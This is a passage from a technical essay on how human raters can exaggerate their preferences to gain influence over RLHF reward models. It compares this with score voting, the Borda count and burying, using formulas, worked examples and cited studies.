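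These findings affect how developers should use consistency checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or giving less weight to responses with low test–retest reliability, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments for its model because the "slightly better" ones were unreliable. Both steps make sense for removing noise, but a filter based on repeated pairs would tend to drop the rater who reports a 60% preference by choosing A six times in ten and keep the one who chooses A every time. Passing the filter also doesn't show that a rater judged what the developer intended. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

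## When exaggeration benefits the rater and when it backfires

Always choosing the favored response widens the fitted gap in its favor. This helps a rater who wants the model to produce that response as often as possible. But a rater who wants the model to favor it only slightly may overshoot, and one who is unsure which response is correct may steer the model toward the wrong one.

### Wanting the favored response as often as possible

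Let s be the share of a rater's choices that go to A. With w and q as before (the rater's share of all choices and the others' frequency of choosing A), the pooled frequency is

ws + (1 − w)q

This rises with s, and so does the tuned model's probability of producing A. A rater who wants as much of A as possible should therefore set s to 1. That choice is best for any w and q, so the rater doesn't need to know anything about the other raters.

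A rater who only slightly prefers A would still want A every time, because a slight preference means that A is a little better, not that they want B some of the time. If A is worth 0.41 more to the rater than B, they gain 0.41 each time a response changes from B to A. In the earlier example with w = 0.2, q = 0.45 and β = 0.1, always choosing the favored response raised A's share of the output from 31% to 92%, a gain of about 0.25 per response for this rater (own arithmetic).

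Always choosing the favored response sometimes changes nothing. If developers train only on the majority choice and A already has a clear majority, the label stays the same, so exaggerating neither helps the rater nor does any harm.

The argument assumes that the rater prefers A wherever the model might produce it. This can be false when the 60% is how often the rater prefers a kind of response, as with the earlier rater who thinks the terse answer is better than the chatty one in 60 pairs out of 100. Exaggeration still benefits this rater if the reward model can't distinguish those 60 prompts from the other 40. A language model that is always terse gives the rater the preferred answer 60% of the time, while one that is terse 60% of the time does so only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time (own arithmetic).

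But if the 60 prompts are factual questions and the 40 are requests for advice, the reward model can learn from truthful choices which kind of answer the rater prefers for each, and the language model could give the rater the preferred answer nearly every time. Choosing the terse answer in all 100 pairs would leave the rater with the answer they like less whenever they ask for advice.

### Wanting the model to match one's own preference

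A rater may instead want the pooled frequency to equal their own p. Someone who slightly prefers terse answers might want most answers to be terse, but not all. Setting ws + (1 − w)q equal to p and solving for s gives

best report = (p − (1 − w)q) / w

If the result is above 1, the rater can do no better than choose A every time. If it is below 0, they can do no better than choose B every time. Rearranged, the formula reads

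best report = p + ((1 − w)/w) × (p − q)

So the rater should overstate their preference when the others like A less than they do, and understate it when the others like A more. The correction grows as the rater's share of the choices shrinks. I calculated the table's values with p fixed at 60%.

| Rater's share of choices | Others choose A | Best report | Pooled frequency, sincere | Pooled frequency, deterministic |
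| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 45% | 100% | 48% | 56% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% | 45% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 55% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 68% | 76% |

With w = 0.2 and q = 0.45, the formula gives 1.2, so the rater does best by choosing A every time. The pooled frequency is then 56%, which is 4 points below the target instead of 12.

If the rater makes half of the choices (w = 0.5) and the others choose A half the time (q = 0.5), the formula gives 0.7, so the rater brings the pooled frequency to exactly 60% by choosing A seven times in ten. Always choosing A raises it to 75%, which is three times as far from the target as the 55% that sincere choices produce. If q is 0.3 instead, always choosing A overshoots by only 5 points, while sincere choices fall short by 15. For a rater with this preference and half of the choices, full exaggeration is better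 than none when the others choose A less than 40% of the time.

A rater who supplies a small share w of the comparisons rarely has reason to mix their choices. At w = 0.01, the rater does best by always choosing A if the others choose it less than 59.6% of the time, and by always choosing B if the others choose A more than 60.6% of the time. In the second case, even a rater who prefers A chooses B to lower the pooled frequency of A, which a rater who wanted as much of A as possible would never do.

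The pooled frequency also isn't the frequency with which the tuned model produces A. The two are equal if β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to generate either response. If β is 0.1 instead, a rater who wants A in 60% of the output needs a reward gap of only 0.04, which corresponds to a pooled frequency of 51%. At w = 0.2 and q = 0.45, the rater has to choose A 75% of the time to reach that frequency (own arithmetic). Choosing A sincerely, 60% of the time, misses the target by about 30 points, and so does always choosing A.

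Hitting the target therefore takes knowledge that raters seldom have. Suppose a rater makes half of the choices and believes that the other raters choose A only 20% of the time. That rater should choose A every time, expecting a pooled frequency of 60%. If the others actually choose A 50% of the time, the pooled frequency will be 75%.

Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that anyone who finds an average too low can raise it by overstating their own figure. They note that whether people do this depends on how much they know about the others' judgments and on whether they also care about being truthful.

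### An example with a minimum rule

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of a rater who exaggerates by just the right amount. The raters state probabilities instead of making choices, and each wants the aggregate to be as close as possible to their own opinion. One rater gives the first answer 0.6 and the second 0.4, while all the others give 0.2 and 0.8.

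For each answer, the example takes the lowest probability that any rater gave instead of averaging these numbers, then rescales the two results so that they add up to one. With honest reports, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 0.4, so the aggregate gives the first answer 1/3. If the lone rater reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 2/15, and the aggregate gives the first answer exactly 0.6.

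Exaggerating further would backfire. If the rater reported 1 and 0, the lowest figure for the second answer would be zero, so the aggregate would give the first answer 100% (own arithmetic). That is 40 points from the rater's opinion, compared with 27 points under the honest report.

The lone rater has this much power because the minimum rule lets any one person lower an answer's score, however many people support it. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit responds to the average. Against one opponent, the lone rater could still bring the average to 0.6, but only by reporting 1. Against nine, the honest average is 0.24, and the most extreme report raises it to 0.28 (own arithmetic). The example shows that a rater who wants the result to match their own opinion can gain by exaggerating, but it greatly overstates how much one person could move a pooled reward model.

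### Misstating the reward itself

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who care about what the final model does and who can report any reward function they like. They test a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each labeler's reward function separately and looks for the model with the highest total reward. (The "pessimistic" part is an allowance for estimation error, which their examples remove by assuming plenty of data.)

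In their two-labeler example, responses have two features. The first labeler cares only about the first feature, and the second labeler only about the second. A balanced response scores 1/2 on both features, and a lopsided one scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. With honest reports, the balanced response has a total reward of 1 and beats the lopsided one, which has 3/4.

The first labeler then claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. Their reported reward for the balanced response falls to zero, which cuts that response's total to 1/2, so the lopsided response wins. The first labeler's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second labeler's falls from 1/2 to 0.

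This gives the rater more freedom than deterministic choosing, which overstates preferences the rater really has. The first labeler made up a dislike, which can reverse their reported preference on other pairs. For example, they would truly prefer a response scoring 0.6 and 0.5 to one scoring 0.5 and 0, but their false reward function ranks the second one higher (own arithmetic). To get the same result by exaggerating only their real taste, they would have to more than double its reported weight.

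The false report also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler, in an example where the second labeler cares equally about both features. In that example, exaggerating a real preference wouldn't help the first labeler, but reporting half of their true reward for everything could, because the method favors whoever seems worst off (own arithmetic). Whether a labeler gains by exaggerating or understating therefore depends on how the method combines the reports.

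Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a worst case, in which one labeler gains almost nothing and everyone else loses almost everything. Suppose ten labelers each get a reward of 0.1 from a popular response. An eleventh gets 0 from that response and 0.01 from an alternative that is worthless to the others (own arithmetic, following their construction). The alternative also has a lot of a feature nobody cares about. The eleventh labeler claims to care only about that feature, and as strongly as the method allows. The alternative then narrowly wins, so the eleventh labeler gains 0.01 and the others lose 1 in total.

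The construction needs the irrelevant feature because the method adds up the labelers' rewards and limits the size of each one. In a pooled fit, the eleventh labeler could reverse the order just by always choosing the alternative. If all eleven make the same number of choices and report sincerely, the ten choose the alternative 47.5% of the time and the eleventh chooses it just over 50% of the time, so the popular response leads with 52% of the choices. If the eleventh always chooses the alternative, it leads with 52%. One labeler can reverse the order because the other ten have a weak preference and report it sincerely. If they also chose their favorite every time, the alternative would get only 9% of the choices.

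### When every rater exaggerates

When all raters exaggerate, those with weaker preferences can gain at the expense of those with stronger ones. Suppose two raters each make half of the choices, and one has a 60% preference for A while the other has an 80% preference for B. If both choose sincerely, A is chosen 40% of the time overall, but if both always choose their favorite, A is chosen 50% of the time (own arithmetic). This helps the first rater and hurts the second, yet neither can do better by being the only one to return to sincere choices.

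Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, on average, a model trained on raters' pooled comparisons affects each rater's welfare exactly as if someone had picked a rater at random for each prompt and followed that rater's choice. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the comparisons in training resemble those the model faces in use, and that the model picks between two responses with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

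In the random-rater picture, a sincere rater with a 60% preference wastes four turns in ten by picking the response they like less, while a deterministic rater always picks the one they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that once every rater chooses deterministically, the pooled fit becomes strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. A rater could then misreport only which response they prefer, which would make the model produce the one they like less more often.

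When raters always choose their favored response, the data no longer show how strong their preferences are. Suppose nine raters have a 55% preference for A, a tenth has a 99% preference for B, and all make the same number of choices (own arithmetic). If they choose in proportion to these preferences, A wins 49.6% of the choices, so B is slightly ahead. If they always choose their favorite, A wins 90%. Yet if it makes sense to add reward gaps across people, B is better for the group, because the tenth rater's gap of 4.6 in favor of B exceeds the nine raters' combined 1.8 in favor of A.

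Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much total welfare a group can lose this way. The worst cases resemble the example, with a small group that cares a great deal and a large majority that mildly disagrees. They estimated the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and found it was limited in all four datasets because that pattern didn't arise. But as they made the annotators' simulated choices more deterministic, the pooled model's benefits became more uneven across annotators.

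### Taste and belief

Raters sometimes disagree about facts rather than tastes. They may all want the model to learn the correct answer to a math problem but be unsure which of two answers is correct. A rater who reports 60% is then expressing their confidence in an answer, and feigning certainty can make the model less likely to learn the correct one.

Suppose two raters make equal numbers of choices and, based on independent evidence, one is 60% confident in A and the other is 80% confident in B. If both choose in proportion to their confidence, A is chosen 40% of the time overall and the model prefers B. Their combined evidence also favors B. Starting from even odds, multiplying 1.5 to 1 by 1 to 4 gives odds of 0.375 to 1 for A, so B has a 73% chance of being correct (own arithmetic).

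If the first rater chooses A every time, A's pooled frequency rises to 60% and the model scores A higher, even though A has only a 27% chance of being correct. The exaggeration therefore makes the rater less likely to get the correct answer they wanted. If both raters feign certainty, the result is a tie, and the information that one of them had better evidence is lost.

Giving one's best guess every time isn't always harmful, though. Dietrich and List build on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups deciding a yes-or-no question. If the members judge independently and are each right with the same probability, above 50%, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time (own arithmetic). If each member cast a single vote and showed their doubt by voting against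 their best guess 40% of the time, each vote would be right only 52% of the time and the majority about 66%.

When everyone is equally confident, a firm answer hides nothing useful. The harm in the two-rater example comes from hiding a difference in confidence.

Raters who share a goal may still want to exaggerate because they may trust their own judgment too much. When an expert pulls a panel's average up in the way Dietrich and List describe, the panel's estimate improves if the expert is right but gets worse if the others knew something the expert didn't.

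### Votes on a public leaderboard

Voters on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, can declare a tie, which is the closest they can come to reporting almost no preference. When a voter who barely prefers one response names it the winner instead, that resembles deterministic choosing.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated voters trying to raise one chatbot's rank in a public dataset of more than 100,000 votes from the site. The simulated voters could declare ties in early trials, but the researchers dropped that option because naming a winner almost always moved the ranks more effectively.

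With up to 10,000 added votes, about 10% of the dataset, chatbots rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Many of them gained two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so rankings would be harder to change on a leaderboard with millions of votes.

These figures overstate what exaggeration alone could do. Many of the simulated votes went to a response that an honest voter would have rejected, and there are no separate figures for votes that only turned a tie into a win. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, turning it into a win changes the total half as much as reversing a vote. A small change in score can also produce a large change in rank, since a chatbot just below several close rivals can pass them with a slightly higher score.

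The simulation shows what voters could achieve, but not whether they do it. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to move live rankings. Park and colleagues mention that users of online rating systems may give extreme ratings to gain influence, but they offer no data. Neither group observed raters exaggerating while labeling data for a reward model.

Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence from political elections. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and Benjamin Reilly has documented strategic voting there. But those voters were choosing who would hold office, and a paid rater comparing two paragraphs may have much less reason to care about the outcome.

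## How far the comparison with score voting holds

In score voting, also called range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number within a fixed range, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A voter who mildly prefers one candidate to another can give them the top and bottom scores, much as a rater with a 60% preference can choose the favored response every time. Voting theorists have worked out when exaggerating this way helps the voter, and researchers have some evidence on how often people do it. Their results apply almost exactly to a single pair of responses, but less well to three or more.

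### Why strategic voters use the ends of the scale

One ballot can change the result of a large election only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place. Let t(A,B) measure how likely such a tie is between A and B, let u be the value the voter places on a candidate's winning, and let s be the score the voter gives. If a ballot's chance of breaking the tie is proportional to the difference between the two scores, its expected benefit is the sum, over all pairs of candidates, of

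t(A,B) × (u(A) − u(B)) × (s(A) − s(B))

This is linear in each score, so raising B's score by 0.1 helps or hurts the voter by the same amount whether it starts at 0.2 or at 0.7. The voter should therefore set each score to the maximum if raising it helps and to the minimum if raising it hurts.

Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a voter, who gives A the top score of 1 and C the bottom score of 0 (own arithmetic). Each unit of score for B gains the voter 6 × t(B,C) by helping B beat C, but loses 4 × t(A,B) by helping B beat A, where t is the likelihood of a tie between the two options. If the two ties are equally likely, the voter should give B a 1. If a tie between A and B is twice as likely as one between B and C, the voter should give B a 0.

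In *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, Smith (2005) proves that a ballot of only top and bottom scores is optimal, or negligibly worse than optimal, in either of two cases. In the first, near-ties for first place are very unlikely, three-way near-ties have negligible probability, and the chance of breaking a tie is proportional to the score difference. In the second, the voter can order the candidates so that each is vastly more likely to win than the next. Smith also shows that a voter who knows everyone else's ballots can do no better than to give the top score to their favorite among the candidates who can still win and to anyone they like better, and the bottom score to the rest.

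These conditions usually fail in small elections. In one of Smith's examples, a voter values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, and knows only that there are two possibilities for the other voters' totals.

| Voter's scores for A, B, C | Winner if the others' totals are 1, 1.1, 1 | Winner if the others' totals are 0, 1.1, 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | A | C |
| 1, 1, 0 | B | B |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A | B |

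The honest ballot, 1, 0.5, 0, gets the best achievable winner in both cases, which neither extreme ballot does. In another example, with one known voter and one random one, the best score for the middle candidate was about 0.58, while the honest score was 0.83. In 25 million simulations, the best score gave the voter an expected value of 0.851, compared with 0.844 for the honest score and about 0.835 for either extreme. When Smith added a second random voter and adjusted the other numbers, the best score's advantage over the top score fell from 0.016 to 0.004.

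Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, extend the argument to other rules that add up ballots. They call a ballot extremal if it isn't equivalent to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. The ballot 1, 0.4, 0 is a mixture because it has the same average effect as casting 1, 1, 0 four times in ten and 1, 0, 0 six times in ten. The ballots 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 are extremal because no mixture of other ballots produces them. Two additive rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, up to a change of scale. Score voting is therefore equivalent to approval voting, in which voters can give only 0 or 1. Like Smith's theorems, this result doesn't hold for small electorates.

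### How often people exaggerate

Real voters use the middle of the scale much more than the theory predicts. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports an experiment from the 2017 French presidential election, in which people who had just voted graded the eleven candidates on an experimental ballot. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, 350 participants used a scale from 0 to 3 and 311 used a scale from 0 to 5. Just 11.7% of the ballots on the shorter scale and 4.5% on the longer one contained only top and bottom grades. For the five major candidates alone, where strategy matters most, the figures were 18% and 8.7%.

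Many participants also gave up influence by never using the top grade. About 84% used the full range of the shorter scale, but only 65% used the full range of the longer one. A voter whose favorite gets 3 out of 5 can put at most three points between any two candidates, while a voter who uses the full range can put five.

An extreme grade doesn't prove that a voter exaggerated. Participants also cast an approval ballot, and only 7% of those who didn't approve of Marine Le Pen gave her an intermediate grade on either scale, compared with at least 40% for Emmanuel Macron. Most of Le Pen's opponents may have thought she deserved a zero.

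The experimental ballots did not affect who became president, and Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted such a rule and its parties and media explained how to use it. Paid raters often have little stake in the result, so they may be more like the participants than like partisan voters.

People's grades also depend on how they read the scale. In Strasbourg, the little-known candidate Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.25 points above the bottom of the scale when grades ran from 0 to 3, and 0.49 points above it when they ran from −1 to 2. Many voters seemed unwilling to give a negative grade to someone they barely knew. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues had found a similar effect of negative grades in the 2012 election. So grades measure preference strength imperfectly even when nobody votes strategically.

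Some supporters of score voting reply that voters lose little by scoring honestly. Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, cites simulations in which a sincere score ballot was about 91% as effective as a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and at least 80% as effective with five. Sincere scoring also takes almost no thought, whereas a voter who attempts strategy may get it wrong. But Shentrup acknowledges that sincere scores can work badly when the voter sees little difference between the two front-runners.

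A rater with a slight preference on a single pair is always in that position. With a 60% preference for A, ten sincere choices split six to four on average, a net of two for A, while always choosing A gives a net of ten (own arithmetic). By this measure, a sincere rater has 20% of the influence they could have had. The share is 60% for a rater with an 80% preference and 90% for one with a 95% preference.

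A score voter choosing between only two candidates may not face this problem. Baujard and colleagues describe a natural way to score sincerely, in which the voter gives the best candidate the top grade and the worst the bottom grade, then fits the others in between. With two candidates, this sincere ballot is also the most extreme one possible. They also describe a voter who reserves the ends of the scale for imaginary candidates who would be absolutely good or absolutely bad. This voter might grade two similar candidates 0.6 and 0.4, the same numbers a rater with a 60% preference must report to be sincere under the Bradley–Terry definition.

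### One pair of responses

For a single pair of responses, the probability that a rater chooses one response acts as that rater's score for it, and the frequency pooled across raters is the average score. Someone who chooses A in six comparisons out of ten has in effect given A 0.6 and B 0.4. The strongest possible report in favor of A is 1 for A and 0 for B, as in a two-candidate score election. A rater who sincerely chooses A 60% of the time is mixing two extreme ballots, giving the full score to A in 60% of comparisons and to B in the rest.

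*Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, by LeGrand and Cytron, studies averages of this kind on sites where people rate films or sellers. It assumes that each person wants the average to be as close as possible to their own rating. The best report then follows the earlier formula for a rater who wants the pooled frequency to match their own preference, with w = 1/n when there are n raters.

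LeGrand and Cytron's example uses five critics' ratings of the film *Videodrome*, which were 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88, for an average of 0.716. If those were the critics' true opinions, the last critic could bring the average closer to their own opinion by reporting 1, which would raise it to 0.74. But if all five kept adjusting until nobody wanted to change, their reports could settle at 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.70. Four of the five would be exaggerating as much as possible, yet the average would be closer to the honest one than when only one critic exaggerated. LeGrand and Cytron prove that an equilibrium always exists and that every equilibrium has the same average.

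### Many responses and the Borda count

With three or more responses, the closest voting rule is the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. The connection follows from the equations for fitting the rewards.

Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often, and P(A over j) is the pooled frequency with which they choose A over another response j. At the best fit, the pushes on A's reward from all its comparisons cancel out, so

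sum of P(A over j) = sum of σ(r(A) − r(j))

where σ is the logistic function and both sums run over all the other responses. The left side is A's total choice frequency. Adding ½ to both sides, as if A had also tied with itself, turns the right side into f(r(A)), where

f(t) = sum of σ(t − r(j)) over all responses, including A

The function f is the same for every response and rises with t. A response with a larger total therefore has a higher reward, so the fit ranks responses by their totals.

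Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF when raters disagree because of factors missing from the reward model's input. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity, which is much older, to Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. It is also familiar from sports. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains, the model ranks teams by their won–lost records if they all play each other equally often.

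The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward. If one response wins every comparison, no finite set of rewards fits best, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards. This keeps the rewards finite and preserves the ranking.

Suppose a rater's own rewards for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. If they choose sincerely, they pick A over B and B over C 59.9% of the time each, and A over C 69.0% of the time (our calculation).

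| Response | Points from sincere choices | Points from deterministic choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.599 + 0.690 = 1.29 | 2 |
| B | 0.401 + 0.599 = 1.00 | 1 |
| C | 0.310 + 0.401 = 0.71 | 0 |

Always choosing the favored response gives the three responses 2, 1 and 0 points, which is a full Borda ballot. A's lead over C grows from 0.58 to 2 points, a factor of about three and a half. If each rater makes the same number of choices, this rater could outweigh three sincere raters with exactly opposite preferences, but not four.

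Deterministic choices exaggerate some of the rater's preferences more than others. If the rater's rewards for A, B and C were 0.8, 0.7 and 0, sincere choices would give 1.21, 1.14 and 0.64 points, and deterministic ones would still give 2, 1 and 0. A's lead over B would grow about 14 times, while B's lead over C would only double. A score voter with these preferences might give both A and B the top score, but deterministic choices always put the same distance between neighbors in the ranking.

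### When the best ballot reverses a preference

Deterministic choosing turns a rater's preferences into an honest Borda ballot, which isn't always the most effective ballot. A voter can help a favorite by ranking its closest rival below a candidate they like even less. This is an example of burying, which Green-Armytage (2013) defines in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* as lowering a candidate's rank or score to stop that candidate from winning.

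Suppose the rater with rewards 0.8, 0.4 and 0 makes 20% of the choices on each pair. The other raters choose A over B 40% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 70%. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how often the tuned model produces A if β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to generate each response.

| Rater's choices | A's total | B's total | C's total | Share of output that is A |
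| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Always the favored response | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Same, but always C over B | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 90% |

A rater can put A ahead by burying B, but not just by always choosing the favored response. Burying B has almost no downside for the rater here because C remains very rare in the output. However, it requires the rater to say that C is better than B while believing the opposite. A rater with steady preferences can always choose the favored response without making such a false statement.

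Burying can require reordering much of the ranking. In one of Smith's Borda examples, a voter values five candidates, A to E, at 40, 60, 25, 75 and 10, and a poll ranks them A, B, C, D, E. An honest ballot gives them 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0 points, while the most effective ballot gives them 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2. A, the front-runner, drops to last, and E, the voter's least favorite, moves up to third.

If many voters bury their favorite's rivals, everyone can end up worse off. Smith describes three equally large groups, who favor A, B and C respectively, and a fourth candidate, D, whom everyone considers the worst. Each group ranks D second to hold down its favorite's two rivals. D then wins with an average of 2 points per ballot, while A, B and C get about 1.33 each if voters split their remaining points evenly between the two rivals (own arithmetic).

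Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport, because Borda voters do. In their model, a rater's choice on a pair is fixed once everything that influences it is known. A rater with steady tastes therefore always makes the same choice on a given pair, and could misreport only by reversing it. Their warning is mainly about burying and similar tactics rather than slight preferences that look strong.

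This is consistent with Wojtowicz and colleagues' result that the pooled fit is strategyproof once every rater chooses deterministically, because they assume a model that chooses between two responses at a time. In the example above, burying B helps the rater because the model can output A, B or C, and a small β magnifies the gaps between their scores.

Score voting is less prone to such reversals. A score voter can lower B to 0 while leaving C at 0, so hurting B doesn't require helping C. Smith proves that a voter never has to give their favorite less than the top score, and never has to reverse a preference when there are three or fewer candidates.

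With four or more candidates and uncertainty about the other ballots, a voter's best ballot under score voting can reverse one of their preferences. Suppose two liberals are almost certain to finish close together, and so are two conservatives, but nobody knows which pair will lead. The voter's best strategy is then to give the top score to their favorite in each pair and the bottom score to the other two. This scores one conservative above one liberal, even if the voter prefers both liberals to both conservatives.

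*Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* roughly estimates how often this happens. It simulates voters with random preferences who compare each candidate with the average of those more likely to win. About 3% of these voters reversed a preference with four candidates, 7% with five, and 30% with ten. In separate simulations with four and five candidates, the ideal strategy improved on the best honest top-and-bottom ballot by only about 0.1%.

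The estimate depends on the source of the uncertainty. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, assumes that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. In a large electorate without tied totals, the best approval ballot then never reverses a preference. The voter approves every candidate they prefer to the front-runner, and also approves the front-runner if they prefer that candidate to the runner-up.

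Green-Armytage used simulations to estimate how often a group of voters could change the winner to someone they all preferred. Of the eight voting rules tested, Borda, score, approval and Coombs were generally the most vulnerable. In most of the vulnerable elections, the group could succeed just by giving its candidate the best possible rank or score and giving the worst to the candidate who would win if everyone voted sincerely. The simulations estimate how often a well-informed group would have this opportunity, not how often voters would find it.

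To gain from burying a response, raters need to know which one threatens their favorite. This is hard to tell because they usually see only two responses at a time and no running totals. Always choosing the favored response doesn't require this knowledge, so it is the more realistic way for raters to gain influence.

### Other differences from an election

**Raters can give a response more points only by taking them from another.** A rater gives one point per comparison, so if each pair of A, B and C is compared equally often, each rater's points add up to 3, however they choose. A score voter who likes both A and B can give each of them 1 and give C 0. A rater who ranks A first, B second and C third gives them 2, 1 and 0. To treat A and B equally, the rater can choose each in half of their direct comparisons, but this takes half a point from A and reduces its lead over C from 2 to 1.5. With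 three responses, a rater's strongest reports are full rankings, which aren't the extremal ballots of score voting. Núñez and Laslier's theorem therefore doesn't make the two systems equivalent.

**Averaging choices can rank responses differently from averaging scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response was worth its number to everyone. From 0.8 up, it was worth twice its number to half of the simulated population and nothing to the other half. Response 0.9 was therefore worth more on average than response 0.79, but it wins only about 50% of its comparisons, while 0.79 wins about 89% (own arithmetic). The fitted rewards closely followed the winning percentages even though nobody exaggerated, whereas averaging honest scores would have put 0.9 ahead.

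**Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so the same increase in a response's total widens a large lead more than a small one.** In score voting, an extra point always adds the same amount to the total. In a Bradley–Terry fit with three evenly spaced responses, raising A's total from 1.0 to 1.1 at C's expense widens the gap between neighbors by 0.13, while raising it from 1.8 to 1.9 widens it by 0.68 (own arithmetic). The order of the responses stays the same, but the size of the gaps affects the tuned model.

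**The list of candidates isn't fixed.** In the earlier example, A beats B and C 60% of the time each and B beats C 76% of the time, so A leads B by 1.20 points to 1.16. Adding a near-copy of C gives A another 0.60 points and B another 0.76, so B takes the lead with 1.92 points to 1.80 (own arithmetic). In a score election, the near-copy wouldn't change the order of A and B if voters kept their scores for both. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in RLHF because language models often produce the same answer in different words. A rater's influence could therefore depend on which responses the developers happened to sample.

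Raters also compare only a few of the possible pairs, so the reward model has to treat some responses as similar. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a model distinguishing few features misses real differences between responses, while one distinguishing many can expose more of the cyclic preferences that no set of rewards can fit. In their experiments, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The responses on offer also change, because the language model changes while developers collect comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this difference from score voting, which Dai and Fleisig had emphasized.

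Score voting picks a winner, while tuning produces a set of probabilities. Halpern and colleagues show that with ideal tuning, responses with higher Borda totals gain more probability relative to the reference model. An exaggerating voter gains only in the rare case where their ballot decides the election, but each of a rater's choices can shift the probabilities slightly. For a rater with a small share of the choices, the shift is roughly proportional to the number of choices they change. The case for exaggerating is therefore similar in both settings.

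*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example of one ballot deciding a score election. Ninety-eight voters rate A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 100. The last voter gives A 0 and B 100, so B wins by two points. If that voter had rated B only one point above A, A would have won by 97.

In the Bradley–Terry version, 98 of the 99 raters choose A 50.5% of the time and the last rater prefers B just as slightly (own arithmetic). If everyone chooses sincerely and makes the same number of choices, A's pooled frequency is 50.5%. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that produces A and B equally often, A makes up 54.9% of the trained model's output. If the last rater always chooses B, A's pooled frequency falls just below 50% and its share of the output falls to 49.9%. The order reverses, as in the election, but the output changes by only five percentage points.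 Training only on the majority choice would bring the effect much closer to the election's.

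## What exaggeration does to reward scale

Deterministic choosing can widen a reward gap even when all the raters agree on which response is better. Suppose every rater has a 60% preference for A. A fraction f of them always choose A, the rest choose sincerely, and all make the same number of choices. The pooled frequency is then

0.6 + 0.4f

and the fitted gap is the log-odds of that figure (own arithmetic).

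| Raters choosing deterministically | Pooled frequency | Fitted gap | Multiple of the sincere gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| A quarter | 70% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| Half | 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| Three quarters | 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| All | 100% | No finite value | – |

Each additional quarter of raters who always choose A widens the reward gap between A and B by more than the previous quarter did. A few sincere raters keep the gap finite. If 99% of raters always choose A and the remaining 1% choose B 40% of the time, raters choose B in four of every thousand comparisons, and the gap is 5.5.

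The order of A and B is the same in every row, so exaggeration does no harm if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of the true rewards leaves the highest-scoring response unchanged. Exaggeration can even help, because, as Pukdee and colleagues note, rewards with large margins are easier to learn. If each of 25 independent choices favors the better response 60% of the time, the majority picks the wrong one about 15% of the time; at 80%, it does so less than 0.1% of the time (own arithmetic).

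The reward scale matters when developers tune a language model because the tuned model's odds depend on the reward gap divided by β. If β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to generate either response, the tuned model produces A 60% of the time when all raters are sincere and 80% when half of them exaggerate.

### When every choice agrees

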